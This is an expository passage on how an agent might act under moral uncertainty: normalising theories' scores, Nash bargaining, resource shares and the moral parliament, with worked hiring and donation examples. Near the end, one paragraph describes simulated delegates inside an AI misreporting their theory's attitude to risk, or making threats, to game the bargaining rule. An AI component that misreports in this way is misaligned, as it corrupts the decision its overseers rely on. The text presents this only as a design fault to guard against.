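Utilitarianism and prioritarianism look like good candidates. Suppose that Annie and Betty are the same age and that a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories count saving the two of them as exactly twice as good as saving one, so we might equate the value of saving one more person. To see what happens, let prioritarianism value a life at the square root of its length:

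| Years lived so far | Gain on utilitarianism | Gain on prioritarianism | One prioritarian unit equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 − 16 = 9 | √25 − √16 = 1 | 9 utilitarian units |
| 64 | 73 − 64 = 9 | √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 | About 16.5 utilitarian units |

MacAskill and colleagues round 0.54 to 0.5, which gives about 18 instead of 16.5. Either way, the two ages give different exchange rates, and neither theory gives a reason to set the rate at one age rather than the other.

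The exchange rate can decide who gets treatment. Suppose an agent has equal credence in the two theories and can give nine more years to a 16-year-old or twelve more to a 64-year-old. Utilitarianism favours the older patient by 3 units. Prioritarianism favours the younger by 1 − (√76 − √64), or about 0.28 of its own units. Those 0.28 units are worth about 2.5 utilitarian units at a rate of 9, so the older patient gets the treatment, but about 4.7 at a rate of 16.5, so the younger patient does.

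MacAskill has proposed that choiceworthiness resembles electric charge. We can measure charge in coulombs or faradays, but whether one object has more charge than another doesn't depend on the unit. If choiceworthiness is like this, comparisons between theories have true answers. An agent would still need a way to find those answers, and there is no obvious way to compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism.

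### Equal ranges

Lockhart proposed a rule for agents that have no way to compare theories' strengths. In each decision, the agent treats every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. This gives all the theories the same *range*, the distance from worst to best. MacAskill and colleagues liken the rule to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate between the same two limits.

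In one of their cases, an agent has equal credence in two theories. The first scores options A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the second scores them at 0, 90 and 100. The Borda rule gives a three-way tie because the two rankings are opposites. Equalising the ranges divides the second theory's scores by ten, so B averages 9 while A and C average 5. B should win, since it is nearly the best option on both theories.

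Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, asking why an agent should equalise the distance between the maximum and the minimum and not, say, between the maximum and the mean. Sen had made a similar complaint about rules for comparing people, and his alternative amounts to equalising the distance between the mean and the minimum. Lockhart answered that his rule treats theories fairly, like an election in which every vote counts the same. Sepielli replied that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly. If little is at stake according to some theory, he thought, we should represent it that way.

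MacAskill and colleagues agree with Sepielli about any attempt to discover how theories really compare. Their own claim is more limited and covers only theories that do not compare at all. No fact settles which of these theories has higher stakes, but the agent still has to decide, and they think equally credible theories should have equal influence across a wide variety of decisions, a principle they call *equal say*.

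A choice of unit can violate the principle when an agent compares average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average wellbeing, with total utilitarianism, which aims at the highest sum. If the agent sets the two theories' stakes equal in worlds with one person, it will follow total utilitarianism on almost every real question about population, because that theory's stakes grow with the number of people and there are billions. If it sets them equal in worlds of 10¹⁰⁰ people instead, it will follow average utilitarianism on almost everything.

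Equal ranges can violate it too. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that classes every act as either permitted or forbidden, and lying as forbidden. The rest of her credence is in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony up to saving 10 billion lives. If she equalises the ranges over all possible decisions, a single lie becomes as bad on the absolutist theory as 10 billion lives of agony on the utilitarian one. She would then be forbidden to lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

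### Two arguments for equal variance

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose equalising the theories' *variance* instead. The variance of a theory's scores is their average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. To normalise a theory, the agent divides its scores by their standard deviation.

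Giving theories equal variance rather than equal ranges reduces the influence of those that put every option at one extreme or the other. For example, a theory that scores half its options at 0 and half at 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. A theory that scores one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5 has a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Equal variance therefore makes the gaps between the second theory's scores about seven times larger, relative to the first's, than equal ranges would.

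One argument for normalizing by variance starts with a uniform theory, one that gives every option the same score. Such a theory has no influence on decisions. MacAskill and colleagues suggest measuring any other theory's influence by its distance from the nearest uniform theory. With two options, A and B, we can plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are its scores for A and B. The uniform theories lie along the diagonal.

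| Theory | A | B | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | −4 | 1 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| T₂ | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| T₃ | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The uniform theory nearest to T₁ gives both options T₁'s mean score, −1.5. In general, a theory's distance from the nearest uniform theory is the standard deviation of its scores times the square root of the number of options. Since the number of options is the same for every theory, T₁ has five times the influence of T₂, and dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives all three theories equal influence.

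This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference on any one option, the result is half the range, which gives Lockhart's rule again. If distance is the sum of the differences over all the options, the result depends on the average distance from the median. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable assumptions can support each of the three methods on this approach.

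The other argument adapts a measure from voting theory. A voter's power is the probability that her vote decides the election, if every way the others could vote is equally likely. MacAskill and his co-authors imagine an agent with no idea how its credence will be divided among moral theories. They add a tiny amount of credence to one theory and ask how much the agent's choice improves, on average, by that theory's own scores. Theories have equal say when this gain is the same for each.

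Variance matters because the size of a gap affects the expected gain in two ways. Suppose the theory scores x above y by g. A little extra credence changes the choice from y to x only if the other theories leave the two options almost level, and the probability of this is proportional to g. When the choice changes, the new choice is better by g on the theory's scale. The expected gain is therefore proportional to g², and the average of the squared gaps between options depends only on the variance. If we counted only how often the choice changes, we would equalise the average gap instead of the variance.

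Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find that this approach can support either variance or the average gap. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only method they can derive on both approaches, and they think it follows from the most natural assumptions each time. This is a real answer to Sepielli, since equal say rules out many ways of setting the scale. But an agent still has to choose how to measure distance or influence, which the theories themselves don't settle. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a researcher who worked on the problem with the three of them, says of their joint search for a principled method that "in a certain sense, this work failed".

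### A case in which the scale decides

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.49 in theory 1 and 0.51 in theory 2, and that nothing indicates how their units compare:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.49 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Both ranges are already 1, so under Lockhart's rule B beats A by 0.51 to 0.49. The standard deviations are about 0.433 for theory 1 and 0.476 for theory 2. Dividing by them gives A a total of 0.49 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.13, and B a total of 0.51 ÷ 0.476, or about 1.07, so A wins. The other methods that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss divide in the same way:

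| What the agent equalises | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | A's total | B's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | B |
| Maximum minus mean | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.65 | 0.97 | B |
| Mean minus minimum | 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.96 | 1.07 | A |
| Standard deviation | 0.433 | 0.476 | 1.13 | 1.07 | A |
| Average distance from the median | 0.25 | 0.475 | 1.96 | 1.07 | A |
| Average gap between two options | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.78 | A |

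Option D causes the disagreement. D is no better than B on either theory, so the agent has no reason to choose it. Without D, each theory would score one option at 1 and the other two at 0, and B would win under all six methods. Adding D spreads out theory 2's scores, so four of the methods shrink them, and its top-ranked option loses under those four. Listing an option twice can also change the variance. MacAskill and colleagues prevent this with the same measure over options that they use for the Borda rule.

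An agent that sets a new scale for each decision can also end up in a cycle. With only two options, all six methods make the gap between them the same size for every theory, so the option with more credence behind it wins. The hiring assistant would then return to its original cycle, regardless of its theories' scores. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any such narrow method produces cycles across decisions, and count this against narrow methods.

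They favour a broad version that sets one scale for all the decisions an agent might face, weighting each decision by its prior probability, the probability the agent would assign it before having any evidence. Those probabilities are hard to specify. In their book with Krister Bykvist, however, MacAskill and Ord prefer the narrow version, as they do for the Borda rule. They reply to the charge of inconsistent comparisons that they use their scales only to reach a decision, not to describe how theories really compare.

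### Small credences and enormous stakes

Where theories do share a unit, expected choiceworthiness can let a very improbable theory prevail. If an agent has credence p in a theory on which S is at stake, and its other theories agree that s is at stake on the other side, it should follow the improbable theory whenever

p × S > (1 − p) × s

A theory with a credence of 0.001 therefore prevails if its stakes are more than 999 times as large. If a theory assigns infinite value to some option and the other theories have only finite stakes, any positive credence in that theory is enough for it to prevail.

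Brian Hedden imagines an agent who is unsure whether average or total utilitarianism is true. A policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. Suppose average happiness is now 1, and a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness. Total happiness rises from 6 billion to 12 billion, while average happiness falls by one half, so total utilitarianism has 12 billion times as much at stake. On expected choiceworthiness, the agent should adopt the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. Hedden thinks this is crazy. He adds that changing the unit doesn't solve the problem, because for any given fall in average happiness, average utilitarianism will still dominate when the population grows a little and total utilitarianism when it grows a lot.

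Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord are inclined to accept the conclusion. This is understandable, since ignoring a small chance of an enormous loss is often a mistake when the uncertainty is about facts. But the conclusion is reliable only if the exchange rate between the theories is, and this rate comes from equating two units that have little in common except that both are called "happiness".

Equal variance limits this kind of domination. With n options of equal size, no gap on a theory can exceed √(2n) standard deviations, which is about 2.8 for four options. If an agent normalises within each decision, a theory with a credence of 0.001 can prevail only when the agent's other theories, taken together, rate the options almost equally. But the agent also discards real differences in stakes. Under the narrow version, utilitarianism has the same influence over whether to prick one person with a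 pin as over whether to let a million people die.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, argues that domination and the lack of comparisons both come from taking the scores from the theories. He suggests that the agent instead ask how much it would desire an option if a given theory were true. These desires share a unit because they all belong to one agent. However, two agents with the same credences in the same theories may then choose differently, because they would care about a theory's demands to different degrees.

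### Whether there is an expectation to maximise

In *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, Côté (2023) argues that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. He also claims that any method of deciding under moral uncertainty must have pathological results. If he is right, replacing expected choiceworthiness with a voting rule would not avoid them.

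Carr is more optimistic about the lack of a shared unit. She calls it the "easy problem" because philosophers have several promising proposals for solving it. Her "hard problem" is how to combine theories that measure how much better one option is than another with theories that only rank options. An exchange rate can't solve this problem, because rankings contain no quantities to convert.

Carr doubts that many credible theories are purely ordinal. Suppose an agent can give $5,000 to a malaria charity, give $4,999, or bomb a school. A purely ordinal theory can rank these options correctly, but it cannot imply that bombing the school is much worse than giving $4,999. Carr thinks it might never be rational to give such a theory any credence. She suggests that many supposedly ordinal theories instead have imprecise scores, much as Chile has no single latitude but extends from 17 to 56 degrees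 south. With imprecise scores, some gaps between options are clearly larger than others, even though none has an exact size.

Her framework can also represent purely ordinal theories by letting their scores vary without limit, but it then gives little guidance. The rules that still work generally exclude only options that another option matches or beats on every theory. In the original hiring case, each applicant ranks first on some theory, so the assistant could hire any of them.

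In *An Axiomatic Approach to Axiological Uncertainty* (2020), Stefan Riedener derives comparisons between theories from an agent's overall ranking of uncertain prospects. If that ranking obeys the axioms of expected utility theory and follows the theories wherever they agree, the agent ranks options as if it were maximising expected value on a common scale. The comparisons are implicit in how the agent trades one theory off against another. This gives them a clear meaning, but it doesn't determine which trade-offs the hiring assistant should make.

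Axioms can also count against the simple average. In *Decision under Normative Uncertainty* (2021), Franz Dietrich and Brian Jabarian show that the average can override an agent's beliefs about risk. If an agent is certain that the correct theory is risk-averse but doesn't know which theory it is, the average is still risk-neutral about the uncertainty between theories. They propose an alternative that reflects the agent's beliefs about the right attitude to risk.

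### Theories of mixed structure

Most discussions of mixed theories consider only rankings and ordinary numerical scores. Tarsney argues that this greatly understates the variety:

- An extreme libertarian theory may only divide acts into permitted and forbidden.
- A theory may recognise infinite values, or several degrees of infinity.
- A theory may score options on two dimensions and use the lesser one only to break ties on the greater.
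- Common-sense morality may measure precisely when the same good goes to different numbers of people, compare only roughly when beauty is at stake, and treat punishing the innocent as something other than a large cost.

On Tarsney's account, an aggregation rule suits a theory if it can use the theory's assessments and responds to all the information in them. Expected choiceworthiness does not suit ordinal theories because it cannot use their assessments. My Favourite Option can use a utilitarian theory's scores, but it does not suit the theory because it ignores how far each option falls short of the best.

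Tarsney considers three general responses. An agent can add structure to the simpler theories, for instance by assigning numbers to an ordinal ranking, but those numbers represent nothing in the theory. It can also reduce every theory to the structure they all share. Tarsney thinks it plausible that the only structure every moral theory must have is a division into permitted and forbidden options, so this could discard nearly everything. Finally, the agent can work in steps, combining similar theories first. Tarsney tentatively prefers this response, despite its conflict with updating consistency.

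MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest a one-step procedure instead. The agent gives each ordinal theory its Borda points, rescales these points and the measured theories' scores to have equal variance, and takes the credence-weighted average. Theories that already share a unit must be rescaled as a group, because rescaling each separately would destroy the comparison between them. The procedure cannot handle every theory on Tarsney's list, since infinite scores, for example, have no finite variance.

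The choice between these procedures can change who is hired. Suppose that consequentialism scores A, B and C at 9, 0 and 10, as before, but that virtue theory and non-consequentialism only rank the applicants. A procedure in stages that ends with a Borda count uses consequentialism's ranking but not its scores at the last stage, so C wins with 110 points to A's 100. In the one-step procedure, the standard deviation is about 0.82 for the Borda points 2, 1 and 0, and about 4.5 for consequentialism's scores. Dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation and weighting by credence gives A about 1.53, C 1.26 and B 1.10, so the assistant hires A.

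## Bargaining among moral theories

Two people can strike a deal without knowing which of them would benefit more from it. Each only has to compare the deal with what she would get if they failed to agree. So bargaining is a natural model for an agent whose moral theories share no unit. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) develop such a model in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, based on a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

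In their model, the bargainers are the theories in which the agent has credence. The *disagreement point* is the outcome if the bargainers reach no agreement. A theory's gain from an option is the score it gives that option minus the score it gives the disagreement point. The agent sets aside any option that a theory ranks below the disagreement point, and from the rest it chooses the one with the largest product

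gain₁^p₁ × gain₂^p₂ × … × gainₙ^pₙ

where pᵢ is its credence in theory i. This is the *asymmetric Nash solution*. The options include lotteries, such as an even chance of hiring A or B, so each theory's scores must represent how it ranks gambles. Theories whose treatment of risk breaks the axioms of expected utility theory fall outside the model.

Rescaling a theory's scores does not change which option the agent chooses, so the agent never has to decide how a unit on one theory compares with a unit on another. Suppose we multiply one theory's scores by 10 and then add 7. The 7 disappears when we subtract the score of the disagreement point, and the 10 multiplies the theory's gain from every option. Every product therefore grows by the same factor, 10^p, and the same option still has the largest product.

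### Dividing a budget

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives an example in which the rule differs sharply from maximising expected choiceworthiness. A donor has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. On each theory, every 1% of the budget is worth 5 points if it goes to the favoured cause and 1 point if it goes to the other. Suppose that the disagreement point gives each theory its worst possible score, which is 100:

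| Share to global health | Health theory's gain | Climate theory's gain | Nash product | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 400 | 0 | 260 |
| 50% | 200 | 200 | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | 240 | 160 | 204 | 308 |
| 70% | 280 | 120 | 200 | 316 |
| 100% | 400 | 0 | 0 | 340 |

The Nash product is largest when the donor splits the money 60 to 40, in line with the credences. Expected choiceworthiness rises with every dollar moved to global health, so a donor who maximises it gives that cause everything. If we multiply the climate theory's scores by 10, the same donor gives everything to the climate instead, while the Nash split stays at 60 to 40. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness will divide a budget only if the causes tie or if each extra dollar does less good than the last.

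Many people feel drawn to splitting their donations when they are morally uncertain, which seems to support Nash's rule, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the rule recommends the split for the wrong reason. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the credence-weighted average of the logarithms of the gains, which favours options that do reasonably well on every theory. But under the rule, a gamble's value depends only on its expected score on each theory. Giving the whole budget to health with probability 0.6 and to the climate with probability 0.4 has the same expected gains as the split, 240 and 160, so the rule ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin. Lloyd is not sure that he shares their intuition.

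### Where the disagreement point comes from

When two people negotiate, there is usually a definite outcome if the talks fail. Moral theories do not literally negotiate, so they have no such outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for this role, including each theory's worst available score, the outcome of doing nothing, and the *random dictator*, which means following one theory drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the credences.

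The choice matters a great deal to the hiring assistant. Using the scores from the discussion of expected choiceworthiness, every applicant gets a zero from some theory, so if the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, hiring any one applicant for certain has a product of zero. The best option is a lottery:

| Disagreement point | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
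| Each theory's worst score | 59% | 41% | 0% |
| Random dictator | 30% | 30% | 40% |

In the second row, the Nash solution is the disagreement point, because any other lottery is worse on at least one theory. If an assistant could not use a lottery and had to hire the applicant with the highest probability in the Nash solution, it would choose A under the first disagreement point and C under the second. The theories, the credences and the applicants' files give no reason to prefer either disagreement point.

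An option that nobody wants can also influence the result. In another case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Abdullah must choose among four applications for a grant. He is unsure whether only humans have moral status or all sentient creatures do, and here we can suppose that his credence is evenly divided:

| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
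| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease that also harms animals | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Without the rat experiment, the worst scores are 10 and 0. Eradicating the disease has gains of 5 and 9, while the other two applications have no gain on one of the theories, so the disease project wins. With the rat experiment on the list, the worst scores are −50 and 0. Cash transfers now have a product of 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the disease project, so they win. (With equal credences, leaving out the exponents does not affect the order.)

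Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst scores only from the *Pareto frontier*, the options that no alternative beats on one theory without doing worse on another. The rat experiment is not on the frontier, so it no longer affects the result. But an application on the frontier still does, even if it is unsuccessful. If the vegan campaigners withdraw, the worst scores among the remaining frontier options are 10 and 9. Cash transfers then gain nothing on the first theory, the disease project gains nothing on the second, and the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin between them.

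The disagreement point can even let a very improbable theory determine the decision. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.99 in a theory that scores two rescue plans at 1 and 0 and doing nothing at −199. The other 0.01 is in a theory that scores the same plans at 0 and 1 and doing nothing at 0. If doing nothing is the disagreement point, the Nash solution is the second plan. The first theory's bargaining position is weak because it scores disagreement far below either plan, whereas the second theory scores disagreement no lower than the first plan. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash rule somewhat more resistant than expected choiceworthiness to domination by improbable theories, but not immune.

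### One decision or many

The verdict also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Her credence is evenly divided between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory:

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
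|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the choices one at a time, the theories disagree about each, and under the Nash rule she tosses a fair coin both times. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 on both theories. If she considers the choices together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which scores 9 on both because she follows each theory on the choice that matters more under that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this dependence on how choices are grouped the *problem of small worlds*.

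Bargaining over everything at once would avoid the problem, but no agent can list every choice it will ever face. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, thinks this shows only that planning is complicated, as it already is for someone with no moral doubts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a more definite answer, that an agent's options are the plans it can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on both matters together, so she should. This is less arbitrary than drawing the boundary wherever one likes, but it means that two AIs with the same credences could reach different verdicts because one can plan further ahead.

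In their 2019 paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness, citing the small-worlds problem and the indifference between splitting and gambling. They softened this judgment in the version published in 2024, where, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues, they say that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than expected choiceworthiness. The comparison is close partly because expected choiceworthiness also has a small-worlds problem once the agent normalises the theories' scores. If Jenny normalises separately for each choice, the two theories have equal influence on both, and each choice is a tie.

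### Nash's axioms and their rivals

Nash defended his rule much as Arrow had attacked voting rules, by listing conditions and asking what satisfies them. He proved that, for a fixed disagreement point, only one rule meets all four of these:

- *Scale invariance:* rescaling a party's scores does not change the solution.
- *Pareto optimality:* no available alternative is at least as good for every party and better for one.
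- *Symmetry:* parties in identical positions get identical results.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives:* removing options that were not the solution does not change the solution.

The rule Nash derived has no exponents, so it treats all parties equally. We can still weight theories by credence if we give each theory one bargainer per percentage point. With 60 identical bargainers for one theory and 40 for another, the product of the gains is gain₁^60 × gain₂^40, which is largest for the same option as gain₁^0.6 × gain₂^0.4. Splitting a theory into two identical versions makes no difference because the total number of bargainers stays the same, though such a split can change the verdict of My Favourite Theory.

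Nash's independence condition has the same name as Arrow's but is a different requirement, a form of contraction consistency that the Borda rule violates. The Nash rule satisfies it only while the disagreement point stays fixed, which is why the vegan campaigners' withdrawal could change Abdullah's decision.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected to the condition in 1957 because they thought that the most a party could gain should affect what it receives. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories, each of which favours a different charity, and has $100 to give. The Nash rule gives each charity $50. Now suppose the second charity can accept at most $50. The agent has lost only options that it was not going to choose, so the rule still gives each charity $50. But this is now the most the second theory could gain, and only half of what the first could.

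Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built this idea into a rival rule in 1975. For two equal parties, their rule gives each the same fraction of its largest possible gain. The first charity then gets $66.67 and the second $33.33, two-thirds of the maximum for each. They replaced Nash's independence condition with the requirement that a party never lose when the options change only in its favour. For two parties, only their rule meets both this requirement and Nash's other three conditions. Since the two rules give different answers here, no rule can satisfy all five conditions.

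Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think the objection has about as much merit for moral theories as for people. But it seems weaker for theories, because they don't have hopes that can be disappointed.

Bargaining is harder still when theories only rank options. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that two parties with purely ordinal preferences have no satisfactory solution. In the budget case, let h be the share of the money that goes to global health, from 0 to 1, and suppose that if talks fail the money is wasted, which each theory ranks level with giving everything to the other cause. Relabelling every split h as h² leaves both rankings unchanged, because the health theory still prefers higher numbers and the climate theory lower ones. A rule that uses only rankings must therefore pick the same number before and after the relabelling. Since the split it first picked is now labelled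 h², this requires h = h². The only solutions are 0 and 1, so one theory gets everything and the other gets nothing.

The argument works only for two parties, and Shapley found an ordinal rule for three. Other rules avoid the problem by counting places in a finite list of options. In *fallback bargaining*, a relative of the rule that Lloyd adopts, each party moves down its ranking one place at a time until all of them accept the same option. This doesn't help the hiring assistant, because each of the three applicants comes last on one theory, so they all tie. Counting places also makes the verdict depend on how many options are on the list, as the Borda rule does.

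### Giving each theory a share of the resources

Plant and Lloyd imagine that each moral theory has a representative who owns a share of the agent's money and time equal to the agent's credence in the theory. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. If they make no deal, each spends their own share, and that outcome is the disagreement point.

In Lloyd's budget case, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the donor splits the money 60 to 40. This split does not depend on the theories' attitudes to risk, whereas the Nash rule's split does under the earlier disagreement points. Suppose health gets a share h of the money. The health theory is risk-averse and scores this outcome at √h, while the climate theory scores it at 1 − h. With the random dictator as the disagreement point, the Nash rule gives health only about half the money,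 as Lloyd shows. If the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, health gets three-sevenths, or about 43%. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less money because it is risk-averse.

Sometimes the representatives do better by trading. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours more births, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong. If f, c and m are the shares of the money that go to a fertility charity, a contraception charity and a malaria charity, the two theories' scores are

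10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m

If each representative funds its favourite, f and c are both one-half, the effects cancel, and both scores are 0. If they agree to fund only malaria prevention, both scores are 3. That agreement is the Nash solution, so the donor should give everything to the malaria charity.

Many decisions involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each representative a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory, and letting the representatives make contracts before the draw. In one of their cases, floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The agent is evenly torn between Peter Singer's view, on which the animals have equal status, and Shelly Kagan's, on which canaries have lower status:

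| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save all the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save all the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft, saving some of each | 16 | 8 |
| Even chance of each view's favourite | 15 | 7.5 |

Both representatives prefer blocking neither shaft to the draw, so they agree to block neither. In the hiring case, no contract improves on the draw for all three theories, so the draw stands, with a 30% chance each for A and B and 40% for C. Some people find it unacceptable to settle a serious moral question by chance, and the co-authors disagree about whether it is. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the draw, in which case the assistant would hire C.

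This approach limits the influence of improbable theories, because a theory with a credence of 0.001 gets a thousandth of the budget however high its stakes are. The market analogy also gives a reason to prefer one disagreement point over others. But it assumes that credence should work like property, and an agent who maximises expected choiceworthiness would reject that assumption.

Plant also worries about moral learning. Suppose a philanthropist with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 in two theories expects that studying ethics would move both to 0.5. One theory's representative would gain resources and the other's would lose them, so they would disagree about whether to study. The example is slightly odd, since someone who expects her credences to move in a particular direction should arguably have moved them already. Still, the agent has an interest in finding out which theory is true, which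 representatives who are certain of their theories don't share.

### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that an agent should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. Newberry and Ord develop the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). The delegates negotiate, trade votes and propose compromises before voting.

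Newberry and Ord favour *proportional-chances voting*, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. A bloc with 51% of the seats can ignore everyone else under ordinary plurality voting, but under proportional chances it expects to lose 49% of the time, so it has a reason to look for a compromise. To avoid acting on an option with very little support, they have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins.

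They illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing her dinner:

| View | Credence | Permissible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare matters | 40% | Pork pie |
| The welfare of vertebrates matters | 30% | Linguine with clams |
| The welfare of all animals matters | 10% | Lentil curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine with clams, lentil curry |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which Kira thinks 50% likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it. This prediction is plausible, but they do not specify a bargaining rule from which it would follow.

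The parliament can also produce the hiring assistant's majority cycle if the delegates consider the applicants two at a time. Newberry and Ord accept that this is a major theoretical defect. Putting more decisions on one agenda makes the problem less serious, but an agenda covering every decision would be too complex to give practical guidance.

### Whether theories can vote strategically

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that almost every voting rule leaves room for strategic voting. If a rule always selects one winner without using chance, works for every set of rankings and can select any of at least three options, then either it has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

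In the hiring parliament, if every delegate votes for her favourite and the plurality wins, C gets the job with 40 votes, against 30 each for A and B. Virtue theory ranks C last, so its delegates would do better to vote for B, who would then win by 60 to 40. The imaginary lottery removes this incentive. Without a deal, moving votes from A to B would only transfer some of A's chance of winning to B, whom virtue theory ranks lower. The delegates must believe in the lottery for this to work, so Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates never learn that it is imaginary.

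MacAskill's reply that theories cannot lie is right about an agent that works out each theory's ranking itself and combines the rankings with a rule. Virtue theory ranks A above B even if a different ranking would lead the rule to an outcome that virtue theory rates higher, and the theory has no representative who could misreport its ranking.

The theorem does become relevant if an AI simulates the delegates as separate processes, each rewarded for advancing its theory, as in "Nash voting", a method for training agents. Such delegates could also manipulate a bargaining rule. When the disagreement point is each theory's worst score, an honest report gets the cautious health theory 43% of the budget. Its delegate would get 60% by claiming that the theory was indifferent to risk. The AI can prevent this by checking each report against the theory itself, whereas an election officer can't check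 a voter's private preferences. Misreporting is therefore a design fault in the system, not a further reason to doubt that theories can be aggregated.

Threats are harder to exclude, because a delegate can make one without misreporting anything. It might threaten to vote for an option that every theory ranks low unless the others give way. The forum post *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* quotes Bostrom as wanting to forbid blackmail among the delegates but having no full specification of what that covers. Distinguishing a threat from an ordinary refusal to cooperate requires knowing what the delegate would have done without a deal, so a ban on blackmail also needs a disagreement point.

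## AI agents built to act under moral uncertainty

Researchers have designed AI systems that give explicit weights to several moral theories and combine the theories' verdicts by a rule. An early proposal of this kind, Bogosian's *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines* (2017), recommended maximising expected choiceworthiness. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Bogosian thought that moral disagreement makes cooperation between engineers, policymakers and philosophers difficult, and that when opinion is divided among many theories, a machine that follows only one is unlikely to be following the right one.

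### From impossibility theorems to uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every outcome. His argument starts from impossibility theorems other than Arrow's. He thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems because it depends on people's preferences being impossible to compare and on people needing a reason to report them honestly. However, honest reporting is not among Arrow's conditions, and an agent whose moral theories share no common unit faces the same problem of being unable to make comparisons.

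Eckersley relies instead on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's theorems about the value of populations. One of them combines four principles that each look plausible:

- There is a possible population, P, whose members are all equally and extremely happy, and which is at least as good as any population of people whose lives are barely good.
- Making everyone in P slightly happier and adding people with barely good lives does not make things worse. Call the result Q.
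- If P gained enough extra people, then Q is no better than R, an equally large population in which everyone is equally happy, at a level slightly above that of the added people.
- R is worse than S, a population of the same size in which everyone is equally happy and slightly happier than in R.

The lives in S can still be barely good, so P is at least as good as S. But S is better than R, R is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as P, so no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy all four principles.

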